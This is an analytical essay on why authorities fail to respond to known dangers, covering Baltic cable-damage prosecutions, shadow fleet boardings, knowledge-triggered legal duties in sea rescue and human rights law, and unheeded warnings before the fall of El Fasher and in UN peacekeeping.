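On 27 August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the ruling. The CML CMI Database, which collects maritime judgments, summarises its reasoning:

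1. The effects of the alleged crime occurred in Finland, so under the territorial principle it was committed there as well as on the ship.
2. Article 92 gives the flag state jurisdiction, but does not stop another state from applying its criminal law to effects on its own territory.
3. Article 97 would exclude Finland if this was an incident of navigation, a term that implies something comparable to a collision, with unintended consequences.
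4. The fall of the anchor could count as such an incident. Once the crew had given false information and carried on for more than three hours without checking the anchor, the events no longer did.
5. Finland and the Cook Islands therefore both had jurisdiction, and it was fair for Finland to hear the case because of the extent of the damage there.

The reasoning is persuasive for the four telecommunications cables, which broke after the officers had been asked about the anchors. It is less persuasive for EstLink 2, which broke almost three hours before the call. Most of the money at stake also concerns EstLink 2, whose owners are claiming about €105 million for repairs and lost income. The appeal court treated the voyage as one course of events, but a court that tries the officers may find it harder to treat the breaks together.

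The case went back to the District Court, but the three officers had already left Finland. By late October 2026, an application for leave to appeal was before the Supreme Court, according to Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026). The appeal ruling on jurisdiction may therefore not be final.

A second case has led to prison sentences, though that ruling is not final either. The cargo ship *Fitburg* dragged its anchor for about 130 kilometres on 31 December 2025 and damaged two telecommunications cables. PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* (2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 the District Court sentenced the captain to three and a half years and the bosun to two years and ten months. The court found that both must have known the anchor was dragging, and that the bosun helped keep the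 ship moving for about two hours after the authorities first contacted it. It also held that Finland had jurisdiction over intentional offences with consequences there.

In both cases the radio call mattered as evidence as well as a warning. Once a crew has been asked specifically about its anchor, it cannot plausibly claim that nobody thought to check. Monitoring staff should therefore call early, ask for a physical inspection and record the answer.

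### The shadow fleet

Russia exports sanctioned oil on a shadow fleet of hundreds of ageing tankers with obscure owners. By July 2026 the European Union had sanctioned nearly 700 of these vessels, according to The Straits Times' *EU naval force boards vessel in Indian Ocean*. Sanctions can bar a tanker from ports and services, but they do not create a right to board it on the high seas.

European governments began to act against some of the ships in 2025. That spring, Estonia detained the *Kiwala*, which had no valid flag, in Estonian waters. In the autumn, French forces boarded the *Boracay* off the French coast, and prosecutors held two senior crew members, as Lrytas' *Suomijos teismas ketina skelbti nuosprendį dėl kabelių Baltijos jūroje nutraukimo* (2025) reported.

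Boardings became more frequent in 2026. In March the British government authorised its forces to stop sanctioned ships in UK waters, and in June marines and police officers boarded the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel. Cameroon had just struck the ship and about 35 others off its register after European diplomatic pressure, according to *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement* (Morgan, 2026). The EU's naval missions also began checking tankers' flags. The Insider reported in November that Operation IRINI, the EU mission in the Mediterranean, had boarded six ships since May to check their flags.

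| Ship | Boarding | Legal ground | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smyrtos* | June 2026, English Channel | No nationality after Cameroon removed it from its register; UK law once officers had confirmed this | Britain held the ship and opened a sanctions investigation |
| *Midag* | November 2026, Mediterranean | Suspected lack of nationality, Article 110 | The EU confirmed a false flag and let the ship sail on |
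| *Soufia 1* | December 2026, Arabian Sea | Suspected lack of nationality, Article 110 | The EU found that it had no flag and let it sail on |

These cases help show whether law or political will was the obstacle, because Article 110 did not change. Governments changed their orders to their navies and persuaded a flag state to withdraw its registration, which gave them a legal ground they had previously lacked. Both were political choices, so some of the earlier inaction came from a lack of will, at least for ships whose flags were already false. For tankers with valid flags outside territorial waters, the law was a real obstacle and still is.

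A government also needs more than the will to act once it has boarded a ship. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may seize a ship just because it has no nationality, or may only inspect it. According to The Insider, a government that detains a tanker also has to find grounds for continuing to hold it, pay for its upkeep and decide what to do with the cargo and crew. Britain could use domestic powers against the *Smyrtos* in its own waters. The EU team that boarded the *Soufia 1* about 70 nautical miles off Oman checked and photographed the ship's papers, then left. The tanker was carrying only ballast, so there was no oil to seize.

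Those two inspections succeeded as flag checks, but they mostly added to the record without stopping the trade, as both ships kept sailing. They may still make it harder for the ships to find insurance or a port. Infokava's *EU boards a Russian "shadow fleet" tanker in the Arabian Sea* (2026) cites a Reuters count of more than a dozen suspected shadow fleet tankers seized by European countries in 2026. Even if all of them were on the EU's list, they would make up only about 2% of the nearly 700 sanctioned vessels.

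### The case for narrow powers

The limits on boarding protect innocent ships. If every state could stop any vessel it suspected, a ship on a long voyage might be searched repeatedly by navies with different laws and political aims. Article 97 has a similar purpose. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed both flag states to prosecute after a collision. Shipping interests and governments found this unsatisfactory, and later treaties allowed only the flag state and the crew member's own country to prosecute.

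Suspicion about cables is also often wrong. In January 2025 Sweden seized a ship suspected of deliberately damaging a cable to Latvia. The prosecutor lifted the seizure on 3 February, about a week after the damage came to light (Swedish Security Service, *Seizure of suspected ship in the cable damage incident is suspended*, 2025). The investigation later established that the break was accidental. According to the Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025), acting quickly secured the evidence that settled the matter. The seizure delayed a blameless crew by about a week, but it gave Sweden an answer that five weeks of watching the *Yi Peng 3* had not provided.

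Martin reports that European officials are increasingly confident that the Baltic cable breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin did not direct them. This weakens the case for treating every dragging anchor as an attack, but the case for stopping the ship is almost as strong, because an anchor dragged by accident damages the next cable just as badly.

Escalation is a stronger objection. A boarding puts armed people on another country's ship, and that country can use the same legal argument to board ships itself. Russia threatened in August 2026 to seize foreign vessels in retaliation, according to Infokava. A government that wanted to harass merchant ships in a disputed sea could also cite a broad European claim to board ships near cables.

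A limited power would address much of this concern. A coastal state could be given the right to stop a ship in its economic zone when tracking data place the ship over a newly broken cable and the crew cannot show that the anchor is secure. The state could then inspect the ship and order the crew to raise the anchor, but it would owe compensation if the suspicion proved unfounded. Arrest and prosecution would require stronger evidence. States would have to agree to such a rule, and those with large merchant fleets would have reason to resist it.

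### Legal grounds and consent before the ship arrives

A planner can test a regime's powers by listing every response it expects to use, from a radio call to an arrest, and the legal ground for each in each sea zone. Besides international permission to board, officers need a domestic law that lets them detain people, seize evidence or hold a cargo, and a port that will accept the ship. If a response has no legal ground in a zone, the plan should name an alternative that needs no such power, such as a surveillance flight or a request to enter territorial waters.

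For responses that depend on consent, the list should name the office in each common flag state that can give it, with a phone number that is answered at night and on public holidays. The *Eagle S* damaged its first cable at lunchtime on Christmas Day. An exercise can start at the same hour with a real call to the registry, and measure how long it takes to confirm the ship's flag and get a decision on boarding. If the flag state takes six hours and a ship can reach the next cable in three, the regime needs another legal route or a way to protect the cable without boarding. The duty officer also needs to know who at home can approve the boarding, because the registry's consent is of little use while a minister is still seeking legal advice.

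## Legal duties that begin with knowledge

A legal power to act does not oblige anyone to use it. For example, a warship's captain who may board a stateless tanker can also choose not to. A legal duty requires action, and many duties to protect people begin when someone learns, or should have learnt, of a danger. Such duties can close response gaps by penalizing inaction, but they can also make gaps harder to find if an authority can escape the duty by not looking for dangers.

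### Distress at sea

Article 98 of UNCLOS obliges each flag state to require the masters of its ships to rescue people they find in danger and people they learn are in distress. Coastal states have a looser duty to "promote" an adequate and effective search and rescue service. The International Convention on Maritime Search and Rescue adds duties to organise that service and cooperate with neighbours. Galani (2025), in *Human Rights Obligations in Maritime Search and Rescue*, reads all of these as duties of due diligence, meaning that a state must make a serious effort with suitable means but does not break the law merely because people drown.

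Under the convention, a boat is in distress when there is "reasonable certainty" that it faces grave and imminent danger and needs immediate help. A rescue centre can also declare distress on weaker evidence, such as when a fault makes distress likely, or when nobody can contact the vessel and wider inquiries suggest trouble. That wording would cover most overloaded dinghies without fuel. But the officer applying it must judge how grave and imminent the danger is, and some governments have insisted that a boat is not in distress unless it is sinking. Galani cites reports that Maltese crews gave migrant boats food, water and fuel and encouraged them to continue to Italy.

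The European Union tried to narrow this discretion in 2014. Its regulation on sea border surveillance lists factors for officers to consider, including:

- any request for help, though this cannot settle the matter alone
- the boat's seaworthiness and the number of people on it
- fuel, water and food
- a qualified crew and working safety equipment
- people who are dead, pregnant or in urgent need of a doctor, and children
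- the weather and the forecast

The regulation also covers passengers who refuse help. The crew must report to the rescue centre, keep watching the boat and take any steps needed to keep the passengers safe without making the situation worse. But the regulation does not weight the factors or specify how many are enough. The *Adriana* met several of them on the morning before it sank.

Galani opposes a stricter definition, because a commander at the scene needs some freedom to judge the risks of a transfer. She wants rescuers to respond to every distress call quickly so that they can assess the boat themselves. A presumption of distress would preserve that freedom and still limit delay. If a boat met three of the listed factors, for example, the centre would have to treat it as in distress unless an officer recorded a reason not to.

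### The Osman test

Human rights law gives the victims of inaction a claim of their own. In 1988 Paul Paget-Lewis, a London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The school had raised concerns with the police months earlier. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights set out when such a failure violates the right to life:

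1. The authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of one or more identified people from a third party's criminal acts.
2. They failed to take measures within their powers that, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid the risk.

The measures did not have to be certain to work, but the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The Court rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count as a breach. The Osmans still lost on this point because the Court found no stage at which the police knew or ought to have known that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk.

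The Court has since applied similar reasoning to rescue. *Safi v. Greece* (2022) concerned a migrant boat that sank near the island of Farmakonisi, killing 11 people. According to Galani, the Court found that the Greek authorities knew about the boat's condition, the bad weather and the women and children on board, yet sent a speedboat with neither enough room nor safety equipment.

*F.M. v. Greece* (2025) concerned a boat that sank off Agathonisi in 2018. According to Detention Landscapes, sixteen people drowned, although a relative on Samos had repeatedly given the coastguard the boat's exact position. The Council of Europe's *Update on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights* reports that the authorities had specific and credible information on the morning of the sinking, but coordinated poorly, provided inadequate interpreting and ended the search too early. The Court found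 a violation of the right to life.

### Callers beyond the border

Both Greek boats sank close to Greek islands. Further out at sea, an applicant must first show that the state had jurisdiction over the people in danger. Papastavridis, in *The ‘Left-to-Die Boat’ incident of March 2011*, describes this jurisdiction as a question of fact: whether the state had actual power over a place or a person. People whom a navy takes aboard are clearly within its state's jurisdiction, as the European Court held in its 2012 ruling on Italian returns to Libya. It is much less clear whether jurisdiction also covers people whose only contact with the state is a phone call to its rescue centre.

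The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2021) address that question. The Committee is a body of independent experts that hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. On 11 October 2013 a fishing boat carrying more than 400 people, most of them Syrian refugees, was taking on water in Malta's search and rescue region, though closer to the Italian island of Lampedusa. A passenger called the rescue centre in Rome. By Italy's account, the first call came at 12:26 and Rome alerted Malta at 13:00. Malta confirmed in writing at 14:35 that it would coordinate the rescue.

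An Italian navy ship, the *Libra*, was about an hour away. Malta asked for it, but Italy refused and sent it only at 17:07, after the boat had capsized. More than 200 people died. The victims' relatives cited intercepted calls in which the navy ordered the *Libra* to move away because it believed Malta would not take charge if Maltese patrol boats saw an Italian warship nearby. Italy replied that it had carried out 23 rescue operations that day and that Malta was responsible for this one. The Committee found that Italy had not clearly explained or refuted the claim about the order.

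The Committee agreed that Malta was mainly responsible, but found that a "special relationship of dependency" had also formed between the passengers and Italy. The passengers had called Rome first, Rome had stayed involved, the *Libra* was close, and Italy had duties under the law of the sea. Italy's decisions therefore affected the passengers directly and foreseeably, which brought them within its jurisdiction. The Committee found that Italy had violated their right to life.

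The European Court took a narrower view in *S.S. and Others v. Italy*. In 2017 a dinghy carrying about 150 people sent a distress signal from the high seas. Authorities in Rome informed those in Tripoli, and a Libyan ship reached the dinghy first and took control of the rescue. Two of the 17 applicants ended up back in Libya. According to Galani, the applicants said the Libyan crew had failed to help them and had obstructed a charity's ship, the *Sea-Watch 3*. They also pointed to Italy's support for the Libyan coastguard.

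In its *Inadmissibility decision concerning Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights declared the case inadmissible because Italy had controlled neither that part of the sea nor the applicants. The Court added that other rules of international law still governed the rescue, but that it had no authority to enforce them.

The facts explain part of the difference. In 2013 Italy kept its own warship away from a sinking boat, while in 2017 the main complaint was that Rome had let a Libyan ship take over. EU Law Analysis (2025) calls *S.S.* the wrong test case because such cases require unambiguous control and causation. But Strasbourg Observers (2025) argues that Rome could have kept control and put the *Sea-Watch 3* in charge at the scene, which would foreseeably have saved lives.

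But the two bodies also applied different tests, since the Committee asked whether Italy's decisions foreseeably affected the callers and the Court asked whether Italy controlled them. Under the Court's test, the 2013 passengers would probably have had no claim against Italy either. Three dissenting members of the Committee made much the same point when they distinguished being able to take control of people from actually controlling them.

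The Committee's approach fits rescue better, because people on a sinking boat depend on whoever answers their call. But it is vague about how close a ship has to be, and it could blur the division of the sea into regions. Galani suggests looking for both knowledge of the distress and the capacity to help. The Court's rule is easier to apply, but it means a rescue centre can know everything about an emergency and still owe the callers nothing under the Convention if the state never takes control of them. The state still has duties under the law of the sea, but victims have no international court in which to enforce them. Andreas Zimmermann, another dissenter on the Committee, thought that Italy had clearly broken the law of the sea by holding back the *Libra*, but that the Committee had no power to rule on that breach.

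### Frontex before the EU courts

People harmed by Frontex have to sue in the European Union's own courts. In practice, their only judicial remedy is an action for damages, according to Verfassungsblog's *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2026). In two rulings on 18 December 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, made that remedy easier to use.

The first case concerned a Syrian family who reached Greece in 2016 and said they wanted asylum. A few days later, Greece and Frontex flew them to Türkiye. The General Court, a lower court, dismissed their claim on the ground that Frontex only gave Greece technical and operational support. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Joint return operations* (2025) rejects that reasoning. Frontex must verify that a written, enforceable return decision exists for every person on such a flight, so it cannot defend itself by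 saying that it never checked. It can also be liable alongside the member state for violations on board.

The second ruling concerned proof. Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, says that the Greek authorities forced him back to Türkiye with a group in 2020. The General Court had found his evidence insufficient. *Time to ring the Bell* (Carlier and Frasca, 2026) describes how the Court of Justice eased his burden of proof. Victims of a pushback can rarely document it, while Frontex is likely to hold relevant information. An applicant therefore needs only prima facie evidence that the operation took place and that he was there, such as his own testimony and a supporting press report. The General Court should then use its powers to obtain Frontex's documents.

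The Court of Justice sent both cases back to the General Court without awarding damages. As of March 2026, Frontex had not been held liable for its involvement in pushbacks, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Restoring the Equality of Arms in Pushback Litigation* (2026). Both cases also concern operations in which Frontex allegedly took part. Someone suing Frontex for seeing a boat and doing too little would still have to identify a duty it broke and show that, for example, a Mayday relay would probably have saved lives.

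### Genocide and influence

A state's duty to prevent genocide extends beyond its borders. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice considered the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. The Court found that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it, but had failed to prevent it.

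The duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learnt, of a serious risk of genocide. The state need not be certain, because waiting for certainty would defeat the duty's purpose. How much the state must then do depends on its capacity to influence the likely perpetrators, which varies with distance, political ties and the limits international law places on its actions. Serbia had financed and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, so it had far more influence than most governments, yet it did not show that it had done anything to prevent the killings.

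A state can't excuse itself by arguing that its own efforts would have failed. The Court reasoned that several states might succeed together if each did what it could. That reasoning addresses the diffusion of responsibility seen in the left-to-die boat case. Although the duty is broad, the Court could find a breach only because genocide had occurred. Serbia also faced few consequences beyond the judgment itself. The Court awarded Bosnia no compensation because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbian efforts would have averted the genocide.

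### Strangers, therapists and children at risk

In most English-speaking countries, private law imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, even when helping would be easy. The main exceptions apply to people who caused the danger, have a special relationship with the victim (as a parent does), or began a rescue and left the victim worse off. French criminal law, by contrast, punishes anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger when they could do so without risk. In 2012 three French charities filed a criminal complaint in Paris over the left-to-die boat. According to Papastavridis, they argued that the French military must have known of the distress, partly because a French aircraft had found the boat.

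*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) widened the exception for special relationships. Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could easily have identified. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later, in October 1969.

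The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. California's legislature later limited the duty to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. It also protected therapists from liability if they make reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. Lawsuits against OpenAI raise the question of what duty a company has to the potential victims of its users.

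The US Supreme Court ruled in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that knowledge of a danger does not by itself create a constitutional duty to act. Social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him. A caseworker visited the home, recorded her suspicions in detail and left him there. In 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. By six votes to three, the Court held that the state had no constitutional duty to protect him from a private person. It said that such a duty arises from the state's restriction of someone's freedom, as in a prison, and "not from the State's knowledge of the individual's predicament".

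The majority also worried about the opposite error, since an official who removed a child too readily could be sued for breaking up the family. Justice Brennan's dissent is more persuasive about how monitoring works. Wisconsin had directed neighbours, doctors and police to report abuse to one department, and once they had reported it, they could reasonably think their job was finished. Because the state had set up a system on which everyone else relied, it had a responsibility that knowledge alone might not have created.

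### Whether ignorance pays

Suppose ten users of a company's service do serious harm each year, and a monitoring system costing $1 million a year would detect eight of them. The company would respond properly to six and mishandle two. If courts award $1 million for each case the company knew about and mishandled, monitoring would cost it $3 million a year. Without monitoring, the company would pay nothing, but six more cases a year would go without a proper response.

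Now suppose the company is also liable for what it ought to have known. If victims can prove that reasonable monitoring would have led to a proper response in four cases, not monitoring costs the company $4 million, and monitoring is cheaper. If they can prove this in only one case, not monitoring is still cheaper. So an "ought to have known" standard helps only if victims can prove what the company would have found, which is difficult when it kept no records.

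Knowledge is also not the only thing that a duty can discourage:

| Duty | What triggers or enlarges it | What it may discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue by shipmasters | Finding people in distress or learning of them | Listening for calls or sailing close |
| Right to life outside a state's territory | Control, or on the UN Committee's view dependency | Taking people aboard or staying involved |
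| Preventing genocide | A serious risk and the capacity to influence | Very little, since states rarely give up influence to avoid a duty |
| Protecting a patient's intended victim | A threat or a professional judgement of danger | Treating violent patients or asking about violence |
| Reporting child abuse material in the US | A company's actual knowledge | Searching for it |

Zimmermann warned that the Committee's ruling might lead states to keep their ships away from boats in distress. The alleged order to the *Libra* suggests that this fear is realistic, though the order came years before the ruling and concerned which country would have to run the rescue. In 2019 EU governments suspended the use of ships in Operation Sophia, their naval mission off Libya, after Italy objected to landing the people the ships had rescued. They kept the mission's aircraft, so they could still see people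 in distress but had much less capacity to rescue them. A state can therefore give up capacity while keeping knowledge, which is a serious weakness in any test that requires both.

The law on online services provides a clearer example of how monitoring can increase a company's liability. In 1991 an American court held that CompuServe, which did not review what others published on its service, was not liable for defamation that it had no reason to know about. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened messages.

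However, other motives can outweigh the incentive to avoid knowledge. American law requires companies to report child abuse material they know about but not to search for it, yet many search anyway. Reputation, pressure from governments and a wish to protect children may all contribute. These motives may be much weaker at some companies than others, since a handful send most of the CyberTipline's reports, but that concentration may also reflect size, because the same companies run some of the largest services.

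### Making it safer to look

"Ought to have known" standards exist in the Osman test, the genocide ruling and *Tarasoff*, but there is little evidence that they change behaviour at sea. In July 2022, the judges in *Safi* condemned Greece's planning of a rescue, and the *Adriana* sank eleven months later. One disaster isn't enough to measure deterrence, but the delay before judgment must weaken it. *F.M.* took more than seven years from shipwreck to ruling, and by then most of the officers who had been on duty may have moved on.

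The best-known evidence on *Tarasoff* comes from Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014), which compared American states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and found that a mandatory duty raised homicides by 5%. This might happen because patients hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment, or because therapists turn dangerous patients away. So large an effect on all homicides is hard to believe, since few killers are in therapy shortly before the crime, and the states may have differed in other ways. Still, the study shows that nobody should assume a duty to warn saves lives.

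A duty to monitor more directly prevents organizations from choosing not to know. Ships must keep a radio watch for distress calls, banks must look for suspicious transactions, and Frontex must check return decisions. Such duties reliably produce monitoring, but not necessarily a response. Few merchant ships answered the Mayday relay in the Channel, and banks file millions of reports that investigators may never open. The duty works best when an inspector can check compliance by looking at a specific document, as with Frontex's flights, and less well when the monitor can comply by passing on everything.

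Protecting people who act in good faith reduces the legal risk of monitoring. Congress gave online services broad immunity in 1996, partly to undo the Prodigy ruling, and companies have since been able to screen content without becoming liable as its publisher. But the same law protects many companies that do nothing, so it reduces the risk of looking without making a response more likely. Better evidence that protection encourages action comes from American laws that shield people from some drug charges if they call for help during an overdose. In 2021 GAO reviewed 17 studies and found a general pattern of fewer opioid deaths where such laws existed. States often adopted other measures at the same time, such as wider access to an antidote, so the laws may explain only part of the difference.

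A well-designed duty would therefore protect a monitor who looks, follows a stated procedure and records the reasons for their decision, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. It would not protect a monitor who did not look, or who looked and did nothing. When records are missing, courts could presume against whoever should have kept them. Carlier and Frasca propose a related presumption for states that fund and work with foreign coastguards. Once applicants present prima facie evidence, the state would have to clear itself with facts and documents.

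An auditor can look for signs that an organisation is avoiding knowledge. These include sensors that are off at the riskiest times, staff who discuss emergencies only by phone, searches that stopped after legal advice, and patrol ships replaced by aircraft with no vessel on call. The organisation may have good reasons for each, such as privacy or cost, but it should have written them down when it made the change.

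## Getting a decision to act: warnings of atrocities in war

Some authorities know about a danger and could lawfully reduce it, but decide that the drawbacks of acting are too great, or never decide at all. Governments often fail to act on warnings of mass killing abroad because the people in danger are foreigners and helping them may get soldiers killed, cost money or damage relations with another government. El Fasher, a besieged city in western Sudan, fell in October 2025 after more than a year of such warnings.

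### The siege of El Fasher

Since April 2023, Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group with roots in the militias that terrorised the Darfur region in the 2000s. By that November the RSF had captured four of Darfur's five state capitals, all except El Fasher. Most of El Fasher's residents belonged to non-Arab communities, mainly the Zaghawa. In West Darfur, the RSF and its allies had already trapped and killed members of another non-Arab community, the Masalit.

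According to the UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026), a team of independent investigators that reports to the UN Human Rights Council, explicit warnings about El Fasher began in mid-2024. On 13 June 2024 the UN Security Council demanded that the RSF end the siege. The African Union warned of dangerous ethnic repercussions. In April 2025 the RSF attacked Zamzam, a displacement camp near the city, and killed more than 1,000 people.

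The Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University analyses satellite images of wars. On 28 August 2025 it reported that the RSF had built more than 31 kilometres of earth walls around El Fasher since May. Walls help a besieging army keep out food and fighters, but these also kept civilians in, as the lab said in the title of its alert. The lab had worked with the US State Department on Sudan in 2023, according to The World's *Tracking atrocities in Sudan* (2023). Any government could read the August alert, but publishing it didn't oblige anyone to reply.

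The army began to withdraw on 25 October, and the RSF entered the city early the next morning. Its fighters shot people in the streets, at the university and at the exits from the city. They killed many at the earth walls, where trenches stopped people from escaping. By one estimate, they killed more than 460 patients and others at the last working hospital. allAfrica's *'El Obeid Must Not Become the Next Crime Scene' Warn UN Investigators* (2026) gives a death toll of more than 6,000 in three days.

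Five days after the city fell, the lab reported at least 31 clusters of objects that looked like human bodies and said that signs of continuing mass killing were "clearly visible", according to Arab News' *New satellite images suggest mass killings persist in Sudan's El-Fasher*. The Security Council had met the day before and condemned the attack.

The UN mission interviewed 320 witnesses and victims and concluded that the only reasonable inference from the RSF's conduct was that it intended to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur communities. The mission is not a court, and the RSF did not answer its questions. The mission also found that nobody had taken effective measures to protect the city's civilians despite the repeated warnings. The Security Council itself had issued one of those warnings, so the danger had already been detected and recognized.

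### Four options in London

Britain is the Security Council's "penholder" on Sudan, so it drafts the Council's texts and leads the negotiations. In 2024, officials at its Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office set out options for protecting Sudanese civilians in an internal paper. *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report* (2025), Arab News' summary of a Guardian investigation, says there were four options, one of which included an international mechanism to protect civilians from crimes against humanity and sexual violence. The government had been warned that El Fasher might fall, with a risk of ethnic cleansing and possibly genocide. It chose the least ambitious option because its aid budget was shrinking.

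The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), Britain's aid watchdog, discussed the internal paper in *UK aid to Sudan* (2025), published on 15 October, eleven days before the RSF entered the city. ICAI credited Britain with doubling its aid to Sudan and neighbouring countries to £231.3 million in 2024–25, but found that there were too few staff to carry out what ministers wanted. The government answered its critics by pointing to its spending and diplomatic pressure, according to Madhyamam's *UK opted against stronger Sudan atrocity prevention plans*. The aid did respond to hunger and displacement, but food and medicine could not stop the RSF from entering the city.

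Nobody knows whether a more ambitious choice would have saved El Fasher. Britain could not have run an international protection mechanism alone. Every other member of the Security Council supported a resolution on protecting Sudanese civilians, but Russia vetoed it. The obstacle was therefore partly legal for any measure that needed the Council's authority.

Despite the veto, governments could still put pressure on the RSF's suppliers. The UN mission found that the RSF appeared to have received military support in breach of an arms embargo. Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur* (2026) calls the atrocities "wholly predictable" and urges governments to speak out against military support for the RSF from the United Arab Emirates, which denies providing any. Public criticism needs no troops or Council vote, and its main drawback is a quarrel with a wealthy partner.

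Britain did more after the city fell. According to ICAI's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review* (2026), it added more than 15 staff, including advisers on atrocity prevention, and in February 2026 launched a coalition of governments to ensure that those who commit atrocities in Sudan face greater consequences. In its own assessment, ICAI noted that the government was now pursuing more of the options from the 2024 paper. At least some of those options had therefore been feasible earlier, but the government had given them too low a priority to fund. The new measures may soon be tested, because the UN investigators warned in July 2026 that another Sudanese city, El Obeid, could be next.

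### How often peacekeepers responded

Until the end of 2020, the UN and the African Union had a joint peacekeeping force in Darfur, headquartered in El Fasher. Peacekeepers in the city might have deterred the RSF, but the UN's own evidence gives reason to doubt that they would have fought it.

For its *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014), the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services studied eight peacekeeping missions with mandates to protect civilians. It conducted 170 interviews and examined the Secretary-General's reports to the Security Council from 2010 to 2013. Those reports described 507 incidents involving civilians. Missions reported an immediate response to 101 of them, or 20%. The share ranged from 68% in Abyei, a small area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, to under 10% in Haiti and South Sudan. In the ten deadliest attacks,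 which each killed about 100 civilians or more, no mission reported doing anything while the attack was under way.

In most incidents, no peacekeepers were at the scene before the attack ended, so distance explains much of the low figure. But when troops were present, they almost never used force to protect civilians. Only four of the missions said they had ever fired a warning shot, and only three had ever fired to kill.

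The 20% figure measures how often missions responded once prevention had failed, not their overall success rate. It excludes attacks that peacekeepers deterred, because these never became incidents. OIOS thought that the missions' presence prevented an enormous amount of violence, though nobody could measure it. The Secretary-General's reports may also omit some responses.

The UN departments that run peacekeeping objected that OIOS had defined the use of force too narrowly, leaving out military work such as escorting civilians to safety, and had undervalued political solutions. This is a fair criticism of the evaluation's emphasis, but it does not explain the 20% figure, because there OIOS counted any political or military intervention during an attack.

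### Why troops held back

OIOS found reluctance to use force at every level of peacekeeping. Members of the Security Council disagreed about when peacekeepers should fight, and so did the governments that supplied the troops. Those governments often kept control over their soldiers. Their commanders in the field asked their own capitals for advice on the mission's orders and followed it even when it contradicted the UN force commander. OIOS knew of no case of a mission reporting such disobedience to the Security Council, or even in its routine reports to headquarters. Military officers reportedly preferred to keep good relations with the contingents.

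Missions also considered themselves too weak to fight. Those in Darfur and South Sudan seemed to have ruled out force altogether. Others misread or underused their powers. When the M23 rebel group took the Congolese city of Goma in 2012, UN leaders argued that their troops could only support the Congolese army, which had fled. But the mission also had a general mandate to protect civilians.

Individual soldiers feared a court martial, loss of pay or prosecution if they used too much force. "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction," one interviewee said, a remark that the International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020) says became widely used in policy discussions. The soldiers also had practical reasons for restraint, because their guidance did not cover what to do if attackers outnumbered them or if opening fire was likely to kill the civilians they were protecting.

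The Congo mission's experience after the fall of Goma suggests that orders and expectations matter a great deal. In 2013 the Security Council authorised a new brigade there to carry out "targeted offensive operations". The mission, which had not needed a better warning to act, gave M23 a public ultimatum and then fought it. The group surrendered later that year. OIOS concluded that a clear mandate was the most important influence on whether a mission would use force. However, the brigade also brought in troops whose governments had agreed to let them fight, so the mandate's wording was not the only change.

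Later reviews describe the same problem, with some improvements. OIOS returned to the subject in its *Inspection of the performance of missions’ operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018), which covered four of the five largest missions, after again finding a risk that missions would not respond. The International Peace Institute (2020) noted that missions had several times failed to act even with adequate warning or with troops nearby. Its *OPSP Factsheet* (2020) reports that after UN reviewers visited South Sudan, the mission there adopted a more mobile posture, shared more intelligence and improved casualty evacuation. Better evacuation could also make missions more willing to act, because a government may accept more risk if its wounded soldiers can reach a surgeon.

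### Monitors without power to intervene

Unlike peacekeepers, the monitoring mission that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran in Ukraine from March 2014 to March 2022 had no mandate to protect people. The OSCE has 57 member states, including Russia and Ukraine. The mission's unarmed civilian monitors watched the front line in eastern Ukraine with patrols, cameras and drones, and published frequent reports, but they could not stop anyone from firing.

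The mission recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017, 300,000 in 2019 and 94,000 in 2021, after the two sides agreed a firmer truce in July 2020. Most were explosions or gunfire that the monitors saw or heard, so the totals depended on where the monitors could go and what their cameras picked up. A violation could be anything from a burst of gunfire in a field to a shell that hit a house.

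The OSCE mission was doing its job even when it recorded a violation and took no further action, because its task was to observe, report and help the sides talk to each other. The armed forces that were firing were responsible for stopping. Russian and Ukrainian officers shared a coordination centre meant to help with this, but the Russian officers left it in December 2017.

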